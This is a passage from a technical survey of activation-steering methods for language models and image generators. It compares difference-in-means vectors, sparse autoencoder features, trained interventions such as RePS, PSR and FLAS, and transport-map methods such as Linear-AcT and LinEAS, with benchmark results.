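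*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared probe directions with difference-in-means directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the better method for steering varied with the behaviour. For deception and awareness of high stakes, a probe detected the behaviour better, but a difference in means steered better. For sycophancy, a difference in means detected best, and a probe that learned which tokens to weight steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused this reversal, because their sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the last word and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference.

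They also measured steering mostly by the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, which can change while the model's own writing stays the same. On real conversations, the high-stakes vector at its largest setting moved that judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes cases, but the score for how strongly the model's own replies showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Li and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence for anyone who wants to control text.

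Difference in means is the sensible first choice, but its advantage is an empirical tendency and worth checking on the model at hand.

### Choosing the examples, the tokens and the layer

Steering vectors can be computed from paired or unpaired examples. Subtracting the activations of paired examples cancels whatever the two examples share. In a multiple-choice pair, both examples contain the same question, so its topic and length don't affect the vector. The letters "A" and "B" produce different activations, but this averages out if each letter is the right answer equally often. However, someone has to write a counterpart for every example, and a multiple-choice letter is very different from ordinary prose. Unpaired texts are easier to collect, especially when the vector is meant to represent a topic, but they are more likely to differ in unintended ways. If most of the positive examples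 are recipes and most of the negative examples are news, the vector will partly represent cooking.

A steering vector can be computed from activations at the last token or from their average across tokens. The last token's activation can summarize the text because the model computes it using all the earlier tokens. Marks and Tegmark found that information about a statement's truth was concentrated at its last word and the punctuation after it. They used the punctuation because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, such as "China", rather than by truth. Averaging makes more sense when the evidence is spread across the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on real conversations, detectors for high stakes scored 0.74 to 0.77 when they used every token and 0.69 when they used only the last, but the last token worked better for sycophancy. These scores measure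 detection, and Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with any last-token direction.

The reliable way to choose a layer for steering is to compute a vector at every layer, add it there and measure the effect on inputs not used to make it. Panickssery and colleagues found that the effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours they tested, so one sweep of the layers may serve several concepts. The layer where a concept is easiest to detect is a poor choice. Bajwa and Poesio detected high stakes best at layer 20 of 32 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10 for both.

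Steering at a poorly chosen layer can work worse than not steering. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards six personas and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the persona. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this probability was 64.3% without steering, 63.9% with steering at a randomly chosen layer, and 61.1% with steering at the single layer where the two sets of activations were easiest to separate.

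One proposed method chooses a layer without a sweep. At each layer, it computes the difference within each pair of examples, treats these differences as points, and finds the shortest tree of lines connecting them all. It then picks the layer where this tree is longest. In the reported results, it beat an earlier method, LayerNavigator, in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four, but this counts the better of two versions of the score each time. The main version alone won seven, tied one and lost seven. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, no way of choosing a single layer improved on the unsteered model by as much as one percentage point. A sweep is still the safer option when there is enough compute to run one.

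**Which tokens to steer.** Panickssery and colleagues steer only the new tokens, which does not change how the model processes the request. Bajwa and Poesio also steer the prompt when they generate text. This applies the vector to more tokens, but it can change how the model interprets the request, so starting with the new tokens is more cautious. If the vector applies at every token, the user can also store it permanently in the model. Li and colleagues did this by adding their shifts to the constant (bias) terms of the attention layers, so steering takes almost no extra computation.

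### Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder provides many ready-made directions. Its encoder converts an activation h into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder approximates h by summing one stored vector d for each active feature, weighted by that feature's value in z. Each d has the same number of entries as h, so it can serve as a steering vector, and AxBench uses it this way by adding it to h.

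Another option is clamping, which holds the chosen feature f at a fixed value α. The program replaces the feature's activation z_f with α, decodes the result, and restores the part of h that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels, leaving

h → h + (α − z_f)d_f

Clamping therefore adds less where the feature is already active and more where it is absent.

The user needs no examples to get the vector, but needs to know which of many thousands of features represents the concept. Language models generate most of the public labels from the texts that activate each feature.

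The main dispute is about these labels. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found SAEs uncompetitive, but they acknowledge that the labels often describe individual words rather than broader ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. When they chose features using their labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

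Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results in *Steering LLMs?* by changing both the features and the labels. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, along with features that scored poorly on an existing measure of steering ability, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

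With the "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma still correctly answered "Bonsoir" when asked how to say "good evening" in French, but then advised drinking responsibly. With the "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and that answer scored zero.

The LoRA comparison favors SAEs because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, many of them awkwardly worded, while the SAE features were tested on short, common tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and it still beat the features. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between features and prompting mostly closed when only the concept score is counted, which easier labels would not fully explain. They also suggest that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately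 for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

Selection probably matters more, because the results cover only the 50 best matches. They show that some features steer well, but not that a good one exists for every concept a user might want. The method also failed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

SAEs are attractive partly because they train without labels, but this method needs at least 50 tagged posts for each topic. AxBench used a similar number of positive examples per concept (72). With that many, a user could compute a difference in means directly or train a better vector. SAEs still have an advantage when one tagged collection covers many topics at once, or when the aim is to understand the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

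### Filtering out accidental differences

Another way to improve a vector is to remove incidental features it picked up from the examples. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) do this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by comparing the target concept with several others. If activations for many concepts vary along some direction, that direction probably reflects topic, style or length rather than the target.

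Their method first averages the activations for each concept, and then averages those averages to get a common centre μ. For each concept c it computes a matrix S_c that records how far, and in which directions, that concept's activations lie from μ. The next step is to subtract the others from the target t:

A = S_t − r × (average S_c over the other concepts)

The number r sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions where the target stands out most from the rest. With these as the columns of a matrix W, and μ_t as the target's average, the steering vector is

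v = WWᵀ(μ_t − μ)

Multiplying by WWᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies within those k directions. The result is still a single vector, which is added to the model's activations at one layer.

To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues skewed the training examples for ten AxBench concepts so that about 90% came from one cluster of topics. Without the filter, the vector pointed mostly in the direction of the overrepresented topics, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the filter, the vector was almost at right angles to that direction and scored 0.543.

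Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of test, the method beat all six steering methods they compared it with. On AxBench it scored 75% to 151% higher than a plain difference in means. The results for Gemma-2-9B are typical:

| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Truthfulness (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
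| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 0.53 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Difference in means scores twice as high in Xenos and colleagues' tests as in the original AxBench tests, which used other layers and a different judge model. Comparing scores within a paper is therefore more reliable than comparing them between papers. Principal components also score higher than in the original tests, probably because Xenos and colleagues tuned how many to keep.

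Prompting still led on AxBench in all three models. The new method led on the other three tests, but the prompt was a weak baseline. It was a single short instruction to focus on the concept, and Gemma did worse on truthfulness with it than with no prompt, whereas the steering methods were tuned for each concept. For personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues also picked the strength with the best score without checking it on separate data. The comparison with other steering methods is fairer because those had the same choice of strengths. Twenty-three human raters who did not know which method had produced each answer also ranked five of the conditions in the same order as the judge model.

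The method also remained effective in long conversations. In a 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B with five concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept fell from 93% to 80% with this method, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), and from 36% to 10% with difference in means.

The filter needs labelled examples of other concepts as well as the target. In one test, using 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and using 50 worked less well than using 20. Someone who steers several concepts already has this data. For a single concept, collecting it may take more work than writing a better-balanced set of examples. The matrices become unreliable when there are very few examples of each concept.

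## Training an intervention by gradient descent

Computing a difference-in-means vector doesn't take the model's output into account, so the vector can include differences that later layers don't use or use for something else. Training avoids this by choosing the vector for its effect on the output. It requires examples of the desired answers and enough memory to compute gradients, but on small models the best trained interventions now match or beat prompting on AxBench.

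### How training through a frozen model works

Each training example has a request x and an answer y that shows the concept. The program adds a vector v at the chosen layer, runs the model on the request and answer together, and records the probability that the steered model gives to each token of the answer. The loss is

L(v) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; h → h + v)

The loss is small when the steered model is likely to write y. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in v to reduce this loss. The model's weights are frozen, so they take part in the calculation but don't change.

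At the last layer, the formula for the next-token distribution shows which way v moves. For a single desired token y, the step is proportional to

u(y) − Σ P(k) u(k)

This is the output vector of the desired token minus the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. When v acts earlier in the network, the same signal is backpropagated through every later layer, so the gradient is zero along any direction that doesn't affect those layers' output.

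A trained vector can still steer poorly. In AxBench, a vector trained with this loss had the lowest average score of any method, 0.026, and scored only 0.001 at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The loss was not the problem, because two later groups used the same kind of loss on the same concepts and layer and scored far higher. Heyman and Vandeputte reached 0.504, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, reached 0.568.

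The most likely cause is the vector's length. In AxBench this was the only learned vector without a fixed length, and the test rescaled it to strengths not used in its training. Wu, Yu and colleagues instead draw a random strength at each training step, so the vector has to work over a range of strengths. They also tried 72 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each pairing of method and objective on the smaller models. Anyone who trains a vector will probably need to do some of this tuning.

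### ReFT-r1 and LoReFT

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one direction w to both detect a concept and produce it. It first gives each token a detection score, with negative values set to zero:

aᵢ = max(hᵢ · w, 0)

It then averages the k largest scores in the text to get a number m, and adds mw to every token's activation. The loss has two parts:

L(w) = −Σ log P(yₜ) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k)

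The first part trains w to make the desired answer likely. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes detection scores on the remaining tokens, so w should respond to only a few tokens. For example, if four tokens have dot products of 3, 1, 0.2 and −1 with w, and k is 2, then m is 2 and the penalty is 0.2λ. After training, the user adds αw at every token, as with a difference in means.

ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as difference in means (0.938 against 0.942) and more than doubled that method's steering score. Training ReFT-r1 to detect concepts as well as steer seems to produce a useful detector without improving the steering. Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vector, which has no detection part, later scored 0.504 and 0.633 at layer 20 of the two Gemma models, where ReFT-r1 had scored 0.509 and 0.630. These results cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' suggestion that learning detection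 and steering together might be the key to further progress.

LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) edits activations within a small subspace, a set of r directions that training chooses. With these directions as the rows of a matrix R, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the intervention is

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. LoReFT replaces the current coordinates with the target and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Suppose an activation has three numbers, the subspace covers only the first, and the learned target is 1. LoReFT then changes (4, 2, 7) to (1, 2, 7) but leaves (1, 5, 3) unchanged, whereas adding a fixed vector would shift both by the same amount. The target is constant in this example, but it can also depend on h through W.

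LoReFT intervenes only on the tokens of the request, which affects the answer through attention. It was the best method after prompting in AxBench, but in tests of the next objective, its extra flexibility did not help on larger models.

### RePS: training to add and suppress a concept

The losses so far reward the model only for writing the steered answer. Preference training also uses the ordinary answer the model would otherwise give, and rewards the model for ranking one above the other. BiPO (2024), an earlier method of this kind, measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this keeps the model too close to its normal behaviour, since the unsteered model is bound to assign a very low probability to a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Vectors trained with BiPO scored only about 0.2 on AxBench.

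Their alternative, RePS (reference-free preference steering), trains the same vector w in two situations. In the first, the program adds w at a random positive strength, and the steered answer s should be more likely than the ordinary answer o. In the second, it removes w from the activations, and the order should reverse. Removal works as follows:

h → h − [max(h · w, 0) / ‖w‖²] w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), which has no component along w. If h already points away from w, h stays the same.

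Let ℓ⁺ be the average log-probability per token of an answer while w is added, and ℓ⁻ the same while w is removed. RePS computes

Δ⁺ = β⁺ℓ⁺(s) − ℓ⁺(o)

Δ⁻ = β⁻ℓ⁻(o) − ℓ⁻(s)

and minimizes −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function. The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the steered answer much less likely than the ordinary one, so unusual concepts get a harder push. β⁻ does the same in reverse. The unsteered model still sets these weights, but it no longer limits how far the steered model can move.

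The table gives AxBench scores. Those for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models are averages over two sets of concepts. The two larger models come from the newer Gemma-3 family, and Wu, Yu and colleagues tested them on 100 concepts with much longer answers, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
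| One vector, ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

RePS beat the ordinary loss in most cases, though only by a little for single vectors on the two larger models. On the smallest model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS also beat prompting, but prompting was clearly better on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The single vector, the simplest of the three interventions, worked best of the three on the largest models. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a wider search of settings might have improved the results of LoRA and LoReFT.

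They then used the trained vectors to suppress concepts by adding them at negative strengths. In the ordinary test, where requests invited the concept, a written instruction to avoid it worked better than the vector on every model, scoring 1.26 against 1.03 on the largest. The vector worked better when users explicitly tried to override the instruction. On 20 rules that a program could check, the vector scored 0.73 on the largest model and the instruction scored 0.28. Larger models abandoned the instruction more easily, presumably because they are better at following whatever the user asks.

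The vector's score in this test depended heavily on the layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it was 0.95 at layer 20 but 0.52 at layer 31, slightly below the written instruction's 0.56.

### Prompt Steering Replacement: copying the effect of a prompt

If prompting works so well, a steering method could try to copy what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measure this directly. They prompt the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and save its answer. They then run the model on that same answer twice, once after the steering prompt and once after the plain request. The text of the answer is identical in both runs, so any difference in a token's activations is the effect of the prompt:

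Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the steering prompt) − hᵢ (without it)

The size of this difference varies greatly from token to token. For sycophancy in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic, and close to zero at many other tokens. A steering vector that adds the same amount at every token cannot reproduce this pattern.

Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) keeps a single direction z but lets its strength depend on the token:

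hᵢ → hᵢ + α · max(hᵢ · w + b, 0) · z

Training fits z, w and b. The middle part works like a small detector that sets how strongly to steer each token, and the user can still adjust α. The intervention can act at one layer, or at every layer with separate parameters for each.

Heyman and Vandeputte compare two training objectives. One minimizes the squared difference between the steered activations and those under the prompt. The other is the ordinary loss, which only trains the model to make the prompted answer likely. In the persona experiments, they discard prompted answers that lack the trait or make little sense, so PSR learns only from the prompt's successful answers and could in principle outperform the prompt.

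The tests covered three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) on three models. Strong steering can make any trait appear while turning the answers into nonsense, so each method's strength was adjusted until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. All the trained methods in this table used the squared-difference objective.

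| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

PSR at all layers matched or beat prompting on every model. Varying the strength by token helped a lot when steering only one layer, but constant vectors at all layers did nearly as well as PSR. Steering at every layer therefore accounts for more of the improvement than token-specific strength does. A constant vector moves the activations at its layer further from the prompted ones than they would be with no steering, but they move closer again in later layers. The model seems able to redistribute the effect of a constant vector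 by itself.

On AxBench, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gain came from including more of the concept in the answers. On the smaller model, the concept score rose from 0.72 to 1.06, while the score for relevance to the request fell from 1.76 to 1.43. The test also favours PSR because its strength was tuned for each concept and it learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers instead of Gemma's own response to a prompt.

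PSR did worse on formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in a set number of sections. These are the shares of answers, in per cent, that followed the instruction:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| PSR, all layers, ordinary loss | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting plus PSR at one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

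One reason is that some instructions contain a detail that changes from request to request. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" need different behaviour, but PSR learns only one direction for each type of instruction. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types with such details, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. On Gemma-2-9B, PSR scored 78.1% and prompting scored 85.4%. The other reason is that a single direction cannot capture everything some prompts do. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the gap between the steered and prompted activations. The ordinary loss worked better in most of these tests because it doesn't require the activations to match.

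The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. Adding PSR to a written instruction raised compliance by 7 to 24 percentage points on all four models, but made answers somewhat less coherent on three of them.

### FLAS: steering in several steps

PSR still moves each activation along a fixed line. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop this restriction too. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), trains a network to act as a velocity field. Given an activation h, a time t and a written description c of the concept, the network returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. The program follows this field in N small steps over a total time T:

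hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The method uses v to compute a new direction after each step, so the path can bend. If v always returned the same vector δ, the result would be h + Tδ, which is ordinary steering with a strength of T.

The network is about the size of one extra transformer layer, with 98 million parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 255 million for the 9-billion one. It attends to the concept's description and to earlier tokens in the text, and computes a separate movement for each token. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 AxBench concepts with the ordinary loss, at random values of T between 0.5 and 2. They added a penalty for moving activations in the same direction for different concepts. Because the description is an input, the trained network can steer towards concepts absent from its training data.

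With three steps and T fixed at 2, FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out concepts with the smaller Gemma and 1.113 with the larger. In one example from the smaller model, the concept was numbers and their formatting, and the user asked how to look after a wooden table. FLAS gave advice with numbered steps, intervals in months and a humidity range, and scored 1.5. The prompted model compared caring for the table to "a number's precise digits" and scored zero.

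Jin and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the smaller model, retraining with one step instead of three lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.837, and ten steps gave 1.020, so three are enough. Preventing the network from using information from other tokens lowered the score by only 0.046. They found that the paths for different concepts start in a shared direction and then diverge, and that the total movement differs a lot between tokens.

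The FLAS paper's experiments show that FLAS works better with several steps. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that effective steering requires curved, token-specific paths, because PSR does very well on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with straight additions at every layer. FLAS acts at only one layer, so curving the path there may partly make up for not intervening at other layers.

The method also slows generation because the network runs three times for every new token. Jin and colleagues found that each token took 1.5 times as long as normal on the smaller model and 1.4 times as long on the larger. They expect optimized code to reduce the slowdown.

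### Has trained steering overtaken prompting?

Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. They took prompting's held-out scores, 0.762 and 1.091, from *HYPERSTEER* instead of running that baseline themselves. In that paper, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tested prompting on 500 concepts they had chosen. AxBench has no public list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew a different set and scored FLAS on 100 of them.

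| Method | Concepts in the test | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | AxBench's 500 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | The same, used in training | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One vector, RePS | The same, used in training | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PSR, all layers | The same, used in training | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 100 used in training | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Prompting | 500 held out by Sun and colleagues | 0.762 | 1.091 |
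| FLAS | 100 held out by Jin and colleagues | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Using the 2-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues estimated that the average for 100 concepts can differ from the average for all 500 by about 0.038 in either direction. The lead of 0.253 on that model is far too large to result from the choice of concepts, but the lead of 0.022 on the larger model is within that margin, so the held-out result there is better described as a tie.

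Answer length may also affect the comparison. Answers in the FLAS tests could run to 256 tokens, compared with 128 in the original AxBench tests, and a longer answer has more room for the concept to appear. On the other hand, FLAS used the same strength for every concept, while the other steering methods in the table could use the best strength for each one.

Trained steering therefore works better than prompting on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and about as well on the 9-billion one. This may not hold for larger models, since these papers report no AxBench results for PSR or FLAS above 9 billion parameters, and prompting still did much better at 27 billion in the RePS tests.

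### Translating between weights, prompts and activations

PSR shows that an intervention can imitate a prompt closely. For sycophancy in the smallest Llama, the activations under PSR from layer 10 onwards were closer to those under a prompt than the activations under two differently worded prompts were to each other. Two further papers examine how far such imitation can go, one starting from fine-tuned weights and the other from the mathematics of attention.

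Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn LoRA fine-tuning into steering vectors. They train a LoRA for each behaviour and multiply its weight changes by a strength s. At s = 0 the model is unchanged, and at s = 1 the LoRA applies in full. They then calculate how fast the activations at a given layer change as each strength rises from zero:

h(s₁, s₂, …) ≈ h(0) + s₁ ∂h/∂s₁ + s₂ ∂h/∂s₂ + …

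Each derivative has the same number of entries as h, so it can serve as a steering vector. The derivative depends on the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many texts to get one vector per behaviour.

The translation is inexact because doubling s does not always exactly double the change in the activations, and that change varies somewhat from text to text. The paper proves limits on the resulting errors, which depend on how sharply the activations curve as the strengths and inputs vary. It also proposes HeRD-Merging, a way of merging LoRAs that reduces this curvature.

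The experiments used three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in every combination, on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Classifiers checked whether each requested style was present. Vectors from the merged LoRAs succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. The merged LoRAs themselves reached 79.9%. This gap suggests that a single added vector misses much of the effect of fine-tuning, although the comparison is uneven because the LoRAs changed every layer and the vectors acted at one.

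The size of the drop varied by behaviour. Bullet points fell from 94.4% to 65.9%, while analogies fell from 74.8% to 19.8%. The advantage over the best other steering method also varied by model. It was 39 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but less than one on Gemma-4-E2B. Since the method starts with a trained LoRA for each behaviour, it best suits someone who already has the LoRAs and wants vectors that can be combined or adjusted separately.

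Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare steering with adding a word to the prompt. An attention head produces a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token it can see. An extra prompt token p joins this average with some weight a_p and value v_p. Steering can instead change an existing token, with weight a and value v, so that it stands in for both:

new weight = a + a_p

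new value = (av + a_p v_p) / (a + a_p)

If the existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 5. This keeps the total weight at 4 and the weighted sum at 20, so the head's output stays the same. Zhu and Zhu prove that a single added vector can make this change, as long as some direction affects the token's weight without affecting its value.

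The proof covers one head at one layer and holds the other activations fixed. A vector that works for one later token is exact for only some other tokens, and the possible error for the rest grows with their distance from that set. Matching a prompt is harder when the prompt is longer or the steering covers more tokens. So the theorem does not show that steering can replace every prompt in a whole model.

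Steering could also work like a prompt by acting only at the start. Zhu and Zhu call this prefix steering. They apply an existing vector at the last token of the request, or over a short run of tokens starting there, and then stop. The effect can last because later tokens can still attend to the altered ones, and the first words of the answer influence the rest.

In reported tests across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less harm to the model's general abilities. It also affected the format of final answers after a stretch of reasoning, long after the steering had ended. When a vector works but damages the text, prefix steering is worth trying before a more elaborate intervention because it needs no new training.

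## Steering image generators with transport maps and vectors

A steering vector shifts activations by the same amount on every input. This can move their average to where it would be with the concept present, but it doesn't change their spread, so some values may fall outside the range that later layers normally receive. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a transport map, a function that moves the whole distribution of activations on neutral inputs onto the distribution that occurs with the concept. Its method, Linear-AcT, had almost no effect when Macocco and colleagues used it to inject concepts into instruction-tuned language models, but it has done much better on image generators.

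### Linear-AcT: one line per activation

Linear-AcT treats each number in a layer's activation vector separately.

1. Collect prompts without the concept (the source) and with it (the target). For a painting style, the target prompts can be the source prompts with style words added.
2. Run the model on both sets. For each number in the vector, average its values over all tokens or image positions, which leaves one value per prompt.
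3. Sort the source values and the target values from smallest to largest, and match them by rank.
4. Fit the line wa + b that brings each source value a as close as possible to its matching target value t.
5. During generation, replace a with (1 − λ)a + λ(wa + b).

The strength λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full map. Least squares gives the slope and intercept directly, with ā and t̄ as the two averages:

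w = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

b = t̄ − wā

The formula printed in the paper divides by the spread of the target values instead, which looks like a misprint.

Suppose the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 3, 5 and 7. The averages are 1 and 5, so w = 4/2 = 2 and b = 5 − 2 = 3. The map is 2a + 3.

| Source | Target | Map at λ = 0.5 | Map at λ = 1 | Difference in means |
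|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |

At λ = 0.5, the value 1 becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, and the average distance to the target falls from 4 to 2. Adding the difference in means, 4, to every value gets the average right but leaves the values too close together. Real activations also differ in spread, as Rodríguez and colleagues found for toxic and harmless sentences in Gemma-2-2B.

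Matching by rank moves one set of numbers onto the other with the least total squared movement. This is the aim of optimal transport, the branch of mathematics behind the method. Because the numbers are matched by rank, the source and target prompts don't have to come in pairs.

Steering one layer changes the next layer's input, so Linear-AcT fits its linear maps in layer order. It fits the first layer's map, switches it on, records the second layer's activations, fits a map to those, and repeats this through the last layer. The user can then merge the maps into the model's own linear layers so that steering adds no running time.

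### LinEAS: fitting all layers together

Fitting each layer's map separately can make steering overshoot its target. Suppose the second layer copies the output of the first. If both maps are fitted on the unsteered model, both are 2a + 3. The first turns 0 into 3, which is the target, but the second then turns 3 into 9. Linear-AcT prevents this by fitting the maps in order. With the first map applied, the second layer already matches its target and needs no change. But ordered fitting never revises an earlier layer's map. Real maps don't match their targets exactly, and a slightly different first map might make every later layer match better.

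Several of the same researchers addressed this with LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering). Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, keep one line per activation but train all the lines at once by gradient descent. Their loss is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. For a single activation, it sorts the steered source values s and the target values t and averages the squared gaps between them:

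W² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

In the worked example, this distance is (9 + 16 + 25)/3 ≈ 16.7 without steering, about 0.67 after adding the difference in means, and 0 with the map 2a + 3. LinEAS adds up these distances over every activation in every steered layer, so a mismatch in a late layer can change the map learned for an early one. LinEAS needs only two unpaired sets of prompts, whereas the trained interventions for language models, such as ReFT-r1, needed examples of the desired answers.

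It can also include a penalty that pulls w towards 1 and b towards 0, which leaves most activations unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity about as much as steering all of them and did slightly less harm to the model's other abilities.

Joint training takes longer. With 32 source and 32 target sentences, fitting took 16 seconds for Linear-AcT and 564 seconds for LinEAS.

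### Results on toxic text

In its original tests, Linear-AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a plain shift by the difference in means, fitted layer by layer in the same way. It did just as well, so the slope of Linear-AcT's line added little on this task. The slope mattered more for concept injection in Gemma, where Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1 and the plain shift at about 2.5.

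For LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences and tested four models. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers, first on an ordinary set of provocative prompts and then on a set designed to be harder.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.0 / 23.1 | 4.0 / 13.4 | 4.3 / 18.6 | 3.9 / 25.2 |
| Prompting | 4.1 / 21.0 | 4.6 / 12.3 | 4.2 / 15.7 | 6.8 / 21.2 |
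| Linear-AcT | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 16.0 |
| LinEAS | 1.1 / 12.7 | 0.7 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 12.1 | 1.9 / 15.4 |
| LoRA, reinforcement learning | 1.1 / 7.9 | 0.8 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 5.1 | 1.3 / 6.6 |

LinEAS beat Linear-AcT on three models and roughly tied with it on DeepSeek. The prompt, a single line asking for a non-toxic continuation, made three of the models more toxic on the ordinary set. This fits Macocco and colleagues' finding that steering removes toxicity better than prompting.

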